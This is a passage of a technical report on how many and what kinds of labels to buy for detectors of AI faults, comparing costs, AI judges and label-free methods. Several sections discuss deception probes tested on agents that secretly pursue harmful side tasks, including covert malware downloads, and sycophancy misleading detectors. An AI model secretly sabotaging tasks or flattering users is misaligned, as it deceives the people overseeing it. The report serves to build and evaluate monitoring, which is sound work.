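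The best trained detector may also need fewer labels than the usual one. When Iqbal and colleagues instead trained a small set of added weights on the open model Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting detector overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two of the five datasets and at most 2,500 on all five. On CLINC150 the lead was marginal, and it disappeared when the label budget also had to include the labels used to choose the best version of the model. Published break-even counts often omit these validation labels, which can outnumber the training labels when the budget is small.

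The image study shows why the horizontal line matters. It uses POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. The probability that the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gives to its answer is already a good detector on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.933 and no labels. Wang and colleagues' detector is a logistic regression on how LLaVA divides its attention between the image, the prompt and its own answer. They emphasise that 50 labels per class bring it within 3.3 points of its score with full training. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the label-free score and the fully trained score each number of labels closes.

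| Labels per class | AUROC | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer probability) | 0.933 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.936 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.943 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.944 | 30% |
| 500 | 0.956 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.962 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 0.968 | 96% |
| About 2,400 (all) | 0.969 | 100% |

The first 50 labels per class provide 93% of full training's gain over guessing, but only 9% of its gain over the label-free score. That 9% is 0.3 points, far smaller than the spread between runs. The break-even count may be near 50 per class, but most of the gain over the label-free score comes after 200.

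The label-free baseline is much lower on image captions. Answer probability had an AUROC of about 0.5 on both of the caption datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, while the fully trained detector reached 0.85 and 0.93 for the same model. Even a poor trained detector would beat that baseline, so the number of labels needed to break even is little help in deciding how many are worth buying.

### Why some curves flatten and others keep rising

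Extra gold labels helped when Shrivastava and colleagues tested their simple substitutes for internal coherence maximization on more data. With about 2,000 training examples, the best of these substitutes had nearly matched gold labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold labels, and training on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve when given the same additional examples without labels, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

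The collapse happened when the model produced new labels between training steps. Setting the labels before training prevented it, but bootstrapping then gained nothing from the larger dataset, probably because the model's labels tend to repeat its mistakes about the task, which extra gold labels can correct. These tests also favoured the label-free methods, because the training data were roughly balanced, every question had an objective answer and no other pattern was more salient than the truth.

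A method can therefore recover nearly 100% of the gap because the ceiling is low. On GSM8K, internal coherence maximization recovered 96% of the gap when the ceiling was 78.1%. If ten times as many gold labels raised that ceiling by 10 points and the label-free score stayed the same, the share recovered would fall to 72%. Nobody has yet run the algorithm on the larger sets.

Deception probes can benefit from even more data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 rows of FIBS, their mostly constructed dataset. They tested them on SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents do office and computer work while some of them secretly pursue a harmful side task. Going from 39,000 rows to the full set raised the average AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in nine of them. The researchers conclude that AUROC shows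 no clear sign of levelling off as the training set grows.

Most of these late gains were small. On the largest Qwen model, almost quadrupling the data raised AUROC by 0.003 for the simplest probe and 0.010 for the axial probe. The one large gain, 0.175 for a small neural network on the model Kimi K3, is weak evidence because it rests on a single sample of 39,000 rows and the network's training settings suited Kimi poorly. Even a small gain can matter when the AUROC is already close to 1. The axial probe on Kimi gained 0.026 and ended at about 0.98, which removed roughly half of its remaining error. But an improvement of 0.01 would not justify paying people to write 114,000 more labels, and the extra rows were worth having mainly because constructed labels are cheap.

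The curves that flatten early mostly come from narrow tasks, where the training and test examples share a source and a format. POPE uses one kind of question about one set of photographs. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that supervised probes performed close to their best with 250 labels. By contrast, FIBS consists largely of conversations with an added question about honesty, while SHADE-Arena consists of long sequences of actions, so a probe has to learn something general enough to carry over from one to the other.

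Training on more varied data usually made no clear difference to such transfer. Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of rows fixed and changed how many of the 28 families of data in FIBS the rows came from. They trained 640 probes and made 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families. More families clearly helped in 16 comparisons and clearly hurt in one. Fifteen of the 16 gains were at 6,000 rows, mostly in comparisons with a single family. At 39,000 rows, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Adding rows, however, helped every kind of probe.

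The number of examples therefore mattered more than their variety in this test, once the data came from more than one family. This result may not hold for other datasets. Nineteen of the 28 families add a question about honesty, so the data may be less varied than one would expect from 28 families. Goyal and colleagues found that adding more instructed lies often made a probe slightly worse at catching other kinds of lie. A buyer should include several kinds of example from the start, but has little reason to keep looking for new kinds if that means collecting fewer examples.

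The size of the detector probably matters too. The image detector has 3,073 weights to learn and the axial probe has many more, while Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A large detector can keep improving with more labels after a small one has stopped. These studies differ in both detector and task, so they cannot show how much each affects the number of labels needed.

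A flat curve can also mean that the detector is not learning at all. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, all 22 methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, including probes trained on about 400 expert labels. In the TRIVIA+ study, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat a prompted judge on the same dataset, so the text does contain a signal that detectors can learn from. If a curve stays flat near chance, the developer should try another kind of detector before concluding that labels have no value.

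### Counting faulty examples

For a rare fault, the number of faulty examples in the training set is a better guide to whether there are enough labels than the total number of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, using 1 to 10 faulty examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added all the available fault-free examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK. For the best five probes, the extra fault-free examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 points on spam and 3 on MASK. With 50 to 150 faulty examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

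Sound examples are easy to collect when faults are rare, since nearly everything a model writes is sound. An operator with five verified faults should therefore train on those five and thousands of ordinary outputs. However, the extra sound examples lowered the spam probes' recall by 3 points when the test used text messages instead of emails.

A language model can also write variations on the few real examples of a fault. Doubling the number of faulty spam examples with these variations raised recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the model that wrote the examples. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and imitations of a subtler fault may be less faithful.

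### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning tries to get more from each label by choosing the examples that people see. The usual procedure is:

1. Start with a small labelled set that contains some faulty examples.
2. Train a detector on it and score the unlabelled outputs.
3. Have people label the outputs about which the detector is least certain, with scores nearest 0.5.
4. Add the new labels, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

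Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested eight versions of this on categories that make up about 1% of the data. Each run began with 100 labelled texts, half of them from the rare category, and added 100 labels in each of ten rounds. On news articles about world affairs, choosing the 1,000 extra texts at random gave an F1 of 0.52, while choosing the most uncertain ones gave 0.69.

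The second task was to find hate speech against religious groups. In practice, a developer would look for the first examples with a keyword search, which would favour some kinds of hate speech over others. The researchers imitated this by starting with hate speech against Muslims only, then measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the final classifier caught.

| How texts were chosen | F1 | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions |
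|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.13 | 49% | 17% |
| Most uncertain | 0.06 | 10% | 2% |
| Least like the labelled set | 0.16 | 53% | 55% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than labelling at random, even though it found 69 new examples of hate speech and random sampling would be expected to find about ten. A classifier trained on only one kind of hate speech may be confident that the other kinds are harmless. Uncertainty sampling then never selects them for labelling, so the next classifier makes the same mistake. That cannot be the whole explanation, because uncertainty sampling also did worse than random sampling when the starting examples covered all the religions.

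Discriminative active learning, in the last row, trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones and picks the texts that look least like anything labelled so far. Of the 101 new examples of hate speech it found, 94 targeted religions missing from the starting set. It reached an F1 of only 0.58 on the news task, where uncertainty sampling worked well. An operator can't know in advance which kind of task they have, and F1 alone would hardly have shown the difference in the table's last column.

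Even with the best method, more than four in five of every hate speech classifier's flags were wrong after 1,100 labels. Silcock and Löwe used a small language model, and a larger one might do better, but their results do not support relying on active learning to make a small number of labels enough for a rare and loosely defined fault. A cautious buyer would compare active learning with random selection in the pilot, on a test set that includes kinds of fault the keyword search was not designed to find.

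## Deciding what kind of labels to pay for

The labelling budget for a detector depends on how many labels it needs and the price of each one. In recent studies, a verdict from a small specialised model cost about a thousandth of a cent, and a usable crowd label cost nearly a dollar. An expert's judgement can cost several dollars. Expensive labels are not always more accurate, so an operator has to compare how much each kind improves the detector for its price.

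### The full price of a label

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six crowd workers £9 an hour to mark hostility towards immigrants in 5,000 German TikTok comments. Some comments needed judgements from several people, so the workers gave 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours. Including the platform's fee, this cost $416, or about 5 cents per judgement and 8 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

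Harder tasks cost more to label. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers identified opinions about particular features of a text's subject, and an example labelled by three people cost £0.41. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers and students decided whether "they" meant one person or several. The crowd price per usable example more than doubled once the researchers discarded the answers of unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay, and students cost less.

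AI prices vary even more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts on whether essays, chatbot replies and other texts met written criteria. The full set cost 6 cents with Jev, the commercial model from the previous section, and about $20 with the most expensive of three low-priced language models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that a single prediction from GPT-5.4 Pro costs 28 cents.

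| Labeller | Task | Price per example |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one to six votes | Hostility towards immigrants | $0.083 |
| Crowd, three votes | Opinions about features | $0.55 |
| Crowd, usable answers only | Meaning of "they" | $0.93 |
| Students | Meaning of "they" | $0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hostility towards immigrants | $0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Opinions about features | $0.36 |
| Self-hosted open model | Opinions about features | up to $0.0025 |
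| Three low-priced AI judges | Meeting written criteria | $0.0004–0.004 |
| Jev | Meeting written criteria | $0.00001 |

These prices mostly leave out the work of writing guidelines. Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators one broad question, but agreement was so poor (a kappa of 0.175) that they split it into two, asking whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. Agreement in the next pilot rose to an alpha of 0.49. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) reports that human annotation took about nine months, including guidelines and hiring, while an AI workflow took less than one month.

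Published labeling costs are worth recalculating. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of human labels for 42,000 lines of lyrics at A$87,500, compared with under A$75 for AI labels. At the stated speed of 120 lines an hour and wage of A$25 an hour, three labels per line would cost A$26,250, and A$87,500 would pay for ten labels per line.

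Someone also has to settle disputed examples. When an expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments, the expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, but on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. An operator can therefore save money by sending experts only the split votes. The full price of a label is then

votes + (share disputed × price of settling one) + set-up cost / number of labels.

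Suppose a team buys 2,000 labels at $0.55 each, which covers three votes per label. Suppose also that a specialist costs $75 an hour, spends 20 hours on guidelines and a pilot, and needs one minute for each disputed example, with one example in five disputed. Each label then costs $0.55 + 0.2 × $1.25 + $1,500/2,000 = $1.55, nearly three times the price of the votes. If the specialist labelled everything at an assumed five minutes per example, each label would cost $6.25 before set-up.

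### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Labels can be wrong fairly often and still be useful for training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that supplied its labels. It typically closed about half the gap between that weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions.

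They called this effect weak-to-strong generalization. Their explanation is that the strong model already represents the task well, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. The weak model's particular mistakes are harder for the strong model to learn. The effect was much smaller for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, which is closer to a detector's work than most of the language tasks are.

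The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. None of the group's changes to the training method helped consistently. The group also points out that an operator still needs more reliable labels to check that a model has generalized in the right direction.

### Dividing a fixed budget between weak and good labels

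*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies the choice between buying many weak labels and fewer good ones. A good label costs 1 unit and a weak label costs 0.1, so a budget of 256 units buys 256 good labels, 2,560 weak ones, or a mixture such as 128 good and 1,280 weak.

The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model. Mallen and Belrose used them to fine-tune Llama 3 8B in two stages:

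1. Train on the weak labels, and stop when AUROC on a held-out set of weak labels stops improving.
2. Continue training on a separate set of good labels, with the same stopping rule.

A buyer of only one kind of label skips the other stage. The held-out labels count towards the budget. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard tests of science, reading and common sense, and the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

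- **Up to 64 units, buy only weak labels.** The buyer can afford hardly any good labels, and too few weak ones to exhaust what they can teach.
- **From 256 to 512 units, mix them.** After enough weak labels the model stops improving, and the rest of the money does more if it buys good ones.
- **From 1,024 units, buy only good labels.** There are now enough of them to train the model almost fully.

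The table gives the highest accuracy for each budget, averaged over three of the tasks.

| Budget (units) | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. At 257 units, a 90% share means roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones, so about half of the budget goes to each. At 1,025 units, only about 4% of the budget goes to weak labels.

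The last column shows the effect of a few-shot prompt, in which the model sees two labelled examples before each question. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points at negligible cost. The two examples had weak labels, and using good ones made little difference. The examples probably help the model recognise the task, as the randomly labelled examples did for Shrivastava and colleagues. Few-shot prompting without fine-tuning reached only 58%, however large the budget.

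These boundaries are rough. Most of the accuracies have standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, and Mallen and Belrose chose the best mixture for each budget by its test score, which a buyer can't do in advance. Mixing became less useful when the weak labels came from a larger, more accurate model, and larger strong models needed fewer good labels. The study did not test whether good labels matter more when a detector has to be over 99% accurate.

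The budgets also exclude the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose first used to train the weak model, about twice as many as their largest budget could buy. The results are therefore most useful to someone who already has a cheap source of labels, such as a general-purpose AI judge or a quick crowd vote. At $1.55 per good label, a budget of 64 units would be about $100 and one of 1,024 units about $1,600. Many operators could afford to buy good labels exclusively at those prices.

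### What later studies have changed

AI labels now often cost far less than a tenth as much as human ones, and some are as good. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,800 human-labelled comments, then on the same number labelled by GPT-5.2. The results were about equal for three models, and the AI labels gave better results for the fourth. With 24,774 AI labels, three of the four models scored 2 to 5 points higher on F1, averaged over the two classes, than the versions trained on human labels. The AI labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human ones.

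*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) found the opposite. With 1,497 labels of each kind, human labels gave an F1 about 3 points higher than AI labels. Using 7.6 times as many AI labels reduced the lead to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The AI labelling cost less than 70 cents.

The quality of the human labels may explain the difference. In the TikTok study, a single crowd worker provided each human training label, and people often disagreed on the task, so the human labels may have been no more accurate than GPT-5.2's. An operator can test whether human labels help by having people and an AI judge label the same few hundred examples, training a detector on each set, and comparing both on carefully labelled test data. If the two detectors score about the same, the operator can buy more AI labels and keep the human labelling budget for testing.

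The operator also needs to compare how confident the classifiers are when they are wrong, which F1 does not measure. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their mistakes with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. If a platform sends only low-confidence cases to moderators, they will see a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

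Better selection can also make weak labels more useful. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether its answer was correct, and kept only the answers rated most likely to be correct. In one test, the weak model was 43.1% accurate, and the strong model was 73.8% accurate before training. Training the strong model on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for the filtered labels and 81.2% for gold labels.

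The choice of floor matters here too. The randomly chosen labels recovered 83% of the gap when the floor was the weak model's score, but only 12% when it was the score of the untrained strong model, which the buyer already has. The filter itself needs correct labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the task's format changed.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that searched for better ways to train on weak labels. On a chat task, they recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for the best result of two human researchers. The copies' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The search also needed correct labels to score each idea the copies tried. It cost about $18,000, enough to buy over 11,000 human labels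 at $1.55 each.

### Mistakes that AI judges share

AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated the severity of safety failures in models' reasoning on a five-point scale. A judge and a person gave the same rating 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. With 80 examples, the first figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the judges may have agreed with people slightly more or slightly less often than another person would. Both figures are raw agreement, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures such as kappa instead.

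Several people voting on an example can correct one another's slips. AI judges correct one another much less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a general test of which reply is better. The three are therefore worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. On pairs of replies from a safety dataset, they averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote scored 68%. Buying judges from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from one company.

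*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result. All nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of the examples, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Unanimous AI votes are therefore weaker evidence than unanimous human votes. An operator who has people check only the examples where the judges disagree will miss these mistakes.

High confidence doesn't identify the safe cases either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of these errors may reflect the raters' unwritten conventions, which no judge could know from the criteria.

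A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without a reference solution. It marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a judge marks shared mistakes as correct, a detector trained on its labels will learn to pass them.

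### When checking a sample is enough

An operator can let an AI judge label most of the data and pay people to check a random sample. This works if the sample is large enough to reveal the mistakes that matter. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 500. People check 100 of the flags and confirm 80, so the judge has found about 400 faults. They also check 300 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and find no faults. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are faulty, so the judge has missed at most 94. Its recall is at least about 81%, which is probably good enough for training labels.

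The same check provides little information about a rare fault. If the judge flags ten outputs and eight are right, it could still have missed 99 faults even when people check 300 outputs and find no missed faults. Its recall could then be as low as 7%. People would have to check about 6,300 outputs to establish that the judge missed no more than two.

The sample should also cover each model being judged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. It recommends checking every pairing of judge and model against correct answers. If the operator needs only an overall fault rate, prediction-powered inference can correct for the judge's bias.

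A small number of human labels can also make AI labels more accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using human labels to adjust the scores of every AI judge on a panel usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the examples the AI is least certain about, and guarantees a limit on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset. How much this saves depends on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

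Having an AI model label what it can and people label the rest can cost more than using people alone. If the model has to read every example, it saves money only when the percentage of examples it settles is higher than its cost per example as a percentage of the cost of a human label. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), AI reduced human labelling by 27% for one kind of violation and by 85% for another. A locally run model cost 6.8% as much as a person, and commercial models cost 34% to 51% as much. At a 27% reduction, running the local model on every video would save about 20%, while running a commercial model would raise the total cost by 7% to 24%. The paper reports a 25% saving with the local model, which matches a calculation that includes the model's cost only for the videos it settled.

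### When a one-off purchase beats a running cost

Some label-free detectors, such as semantic entropy, need several extra answers to every query. A trained detector has a large initial cost but can be cheap to run. Fonseca and colleagues, for instance, trained their hallucination detector once, and it needs no extra answers, while the sampling methods they compared it with drew five per question. The purchase of labels pays for itself after

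N = F / (kg − d)

queries, where F is the full cost of the labels, k the number of extra answers, g the price of one answer, and d the cost of running the trained detector on one query.

This example compares 2,000 labels with a label-free detector that needs ten extra answers. Crowd labels at the full price of $1.55 each cost about $3,100. Expert labels cost $12,500 plus $1,500 for guidelines, or $14,000. Both totals depend on the wages and times assumed earlier. The example also assumes that a query has 500 tokens, an answer has 300, and the trained detector is a small classifier that reads all 800. At the self-hosted price of $0.25 per million tokens, d is $0.0002.

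| Model writing the extra answers | Price per million tokens | Ten extra answers | Queries to recover the cost of crowd labels | Queries to recover the cost of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 input, $168 output | $0.61 | 5,100 | 23,000 |
| Mid-priced model | $1 input, $10 output (assumed) | $0.035 | 89,000 | 400,000 |
| Self-hosted model | $0.25 | $0.002 | 1.7 million | 7.8 million |

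At an assumed 10,000 queries a day, the crowd labels would pay for themselves in half a day with GPT-5.2 Pro, in nine days with the mid-priced model, and in about six months with the self-hosted one. Six months may be too long if users change topic and the operator has to buy new labels. An operator who has already written guidelines for a test set can leave out the $1,500, which roughly halves the number of queries needed for crowd labels to break even. An operator who runs the label-free detector on only a tenth of queries needs ten times as much traffic to break even.

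AI labels change the cost comparison most. GPT-5.2 labels cost a tenth of a cent each, so 2,000 of them cost about $2. Most of the remaining expense is the human-labeled test set, which either detector needs. A detector trained only on AI labels can therefore be the cheaper option even at low traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the two detectors are equally accurate and that the operator would otherwise pay for ten extra answers. In OpenHalDet, perplexity did better on average than semantic entropy, and it needs no extra answers. Compared with a score like perplexity, labels save nothing in running costs, so the extra faults they help catch have to justify their cost. If $3,100 of labels raised recall from 40% to 60% at the same false-positive rate, on traffic with 1,000 faults a month, the detector would catch 200 more faults each month. Over six months, the labels would cost about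 $2.60 per additional fault caught.

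## Checking for failures that a label-free method cannot reveal

Comparing the costs of two detectors makes sense only if both detect the right fault. A label-free method finds a strong, consistent distinction in the data, which may correspond to truth, political leaning, or the opinion of someone quoted in the prompt. The scores can be equally confident in each case, and without labels the operator has nothing to check them against.

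### Why consistency does not single out the truth

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues expected this to find truth because few other features of a model seemed likely to be consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can have the lowest possible loss.

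Let h equal 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a probe gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability p(x⁺) = h and the "No" version p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min{h, 1 − h}]² = 0.

This probe would answer "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to every other question, with complete confidence and no contradictions.

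The second proof starts from any trained probe and replaces both probabilities p with 1 − p for any chosen set of questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the consistency term stays at 0.01. The total loss also stays the same if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does after Farquhar and colleagues' correction to the original formula.

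The proofs show that misleading probes exist, but they don't show that training will find one, or even that a simple probe can represent one. It takes experiments to learn which probe training will find, because that depends on which features are most salient in the model.

### Random words, Alice's opinion and poems about the sun

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods on film reviews that a probe should classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the methods had classified the unaltered reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Two simple clustering methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. The researchers trained contrast-consistent search from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes identified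 the added word every time.

Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked only whether the last word matched the word Alice used, not her beliefs. Either way, an operator would have had a detector that confidently predicted something other than the review's sentiment.

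In a subtler version, Alice answered example questions about the topic of a text. She was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final question did not include her opinion. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. An operator who tested them only on animals and films would have found nothing wrong. The clustering methods mostly avoided this mistake.

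Internal coherence maximization, which looks for labels that predict one another, has a related weakness. Wen and colleagues tested it on the preferences of an imaginary reader who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and that poem always counted as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favours the sun.

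The task is artificial, but the same problem arises with an online community's unwritten rules, because searching for coherence cannot find a rule that the model had no way to learn.

### Features that compete with the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. The methods included prompting, bootstrapping (in which the model labels its own examples over several rounds), contrast-consistent search and probes trained on an easier task. In the first test, described earlier, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. In other versions of this test, the researchers changed the solution's punctuation or tense instead.

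| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

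The researchers suggest that sycophancy did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. A professor's opinion is also normally good evidence, so relying on it is not absurd. But people often state their beliefs in real conversations, and a detector that follows those statements will fail exactly when the speaker is wrong.

The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has a label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods' answers matched political leaning, as they should. But when it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods'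 answers matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

An operator could easily miss that a detector was flagging mostly right-wing or mostly left-wing statements as false, because the list would look plausible and some of the flagged statements would be false. Rewriting the prompt would not reliably fix this, since the prompts in these tests already named the right property.

### Training data with few faults

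Most benchmarks contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, but ordinary traffic contains few faults. This imbalance affects contrast-consistent search, which normalises the "Yes" and "No" versions of claims by subtracting each group's average activations. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

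A simplified calculation shows how quickly the signal shrinks. Suppose that truth moves the activations by one unit in one direction for a correct claim and one unit the other way for an incorrect claim. If a share q of the claims are correct, the variance that truth contributes after normalisation is

4q(1 − q).

The variance due to the difference between correct and incorrect claims falls to 4% of its balanced-data value when 99% of claims are correct, and to 0.4% when 99.9% are. A method that picks the direction of greatest variance will then tend to pick out something else, such as length.

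Canavan and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. On mathematics, probes trained entirely on correct solutions did much worse than probes trained on balanced data, as expected. But probes trained entirely on incorrect solutions did about as well as the balanced ones or better, even though the formula gives zero for both all-correct and all-incorrect training data. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

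The results were worse on a task closer to an operator's needs. GPT-4o mini wrote sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), some to do a task honestly and others to also download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75 AUROC at telling malicious commands from safe ones.

Performance was already low when half the sequences were safe, so balancing the data would not have solved the problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same team's summary of the study, attributes the failure partly to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences were of similar length, so a method that sorted them by length would not have distinguished them.

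The exception was an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It never saw the shell commands during training, so their balance could not affect it. The probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that contrast-consistent search reached with balanced data, so switching to the probe would not have helped an operator using the smaller model.

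### Questions with no right answer

A detector should give middling scores to claims that the model cannot settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½Vₘ / [½Vₘ + ½Vₚ + ¼(μₘ − μₚ)²],

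where V is the variance of the scores and μ their average, for mathematics (m) and politics (p). The measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It approaches 100% if every political claim gets the same score, in the middle of the range for mathematics.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the mathematics and political scores have the same average, 60% means that the mathematics scores are spread only about 22% more widely. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Others treated the political claims as matters of fact, and bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

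The mixture is unrealistic, as the researchers admit, and the sharp contrast between the two subjects may have made some methods look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. Methods that use labels can be overconfident too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained to sort statements into true and false often confidently misclassified statements that were neither. Probes with a third category did much better. Anyone buying labels for factual accuracy should therefore let annotators answer "cannot tell" and train the detector on those answers too.

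### Combining several detectors and adding easy labels

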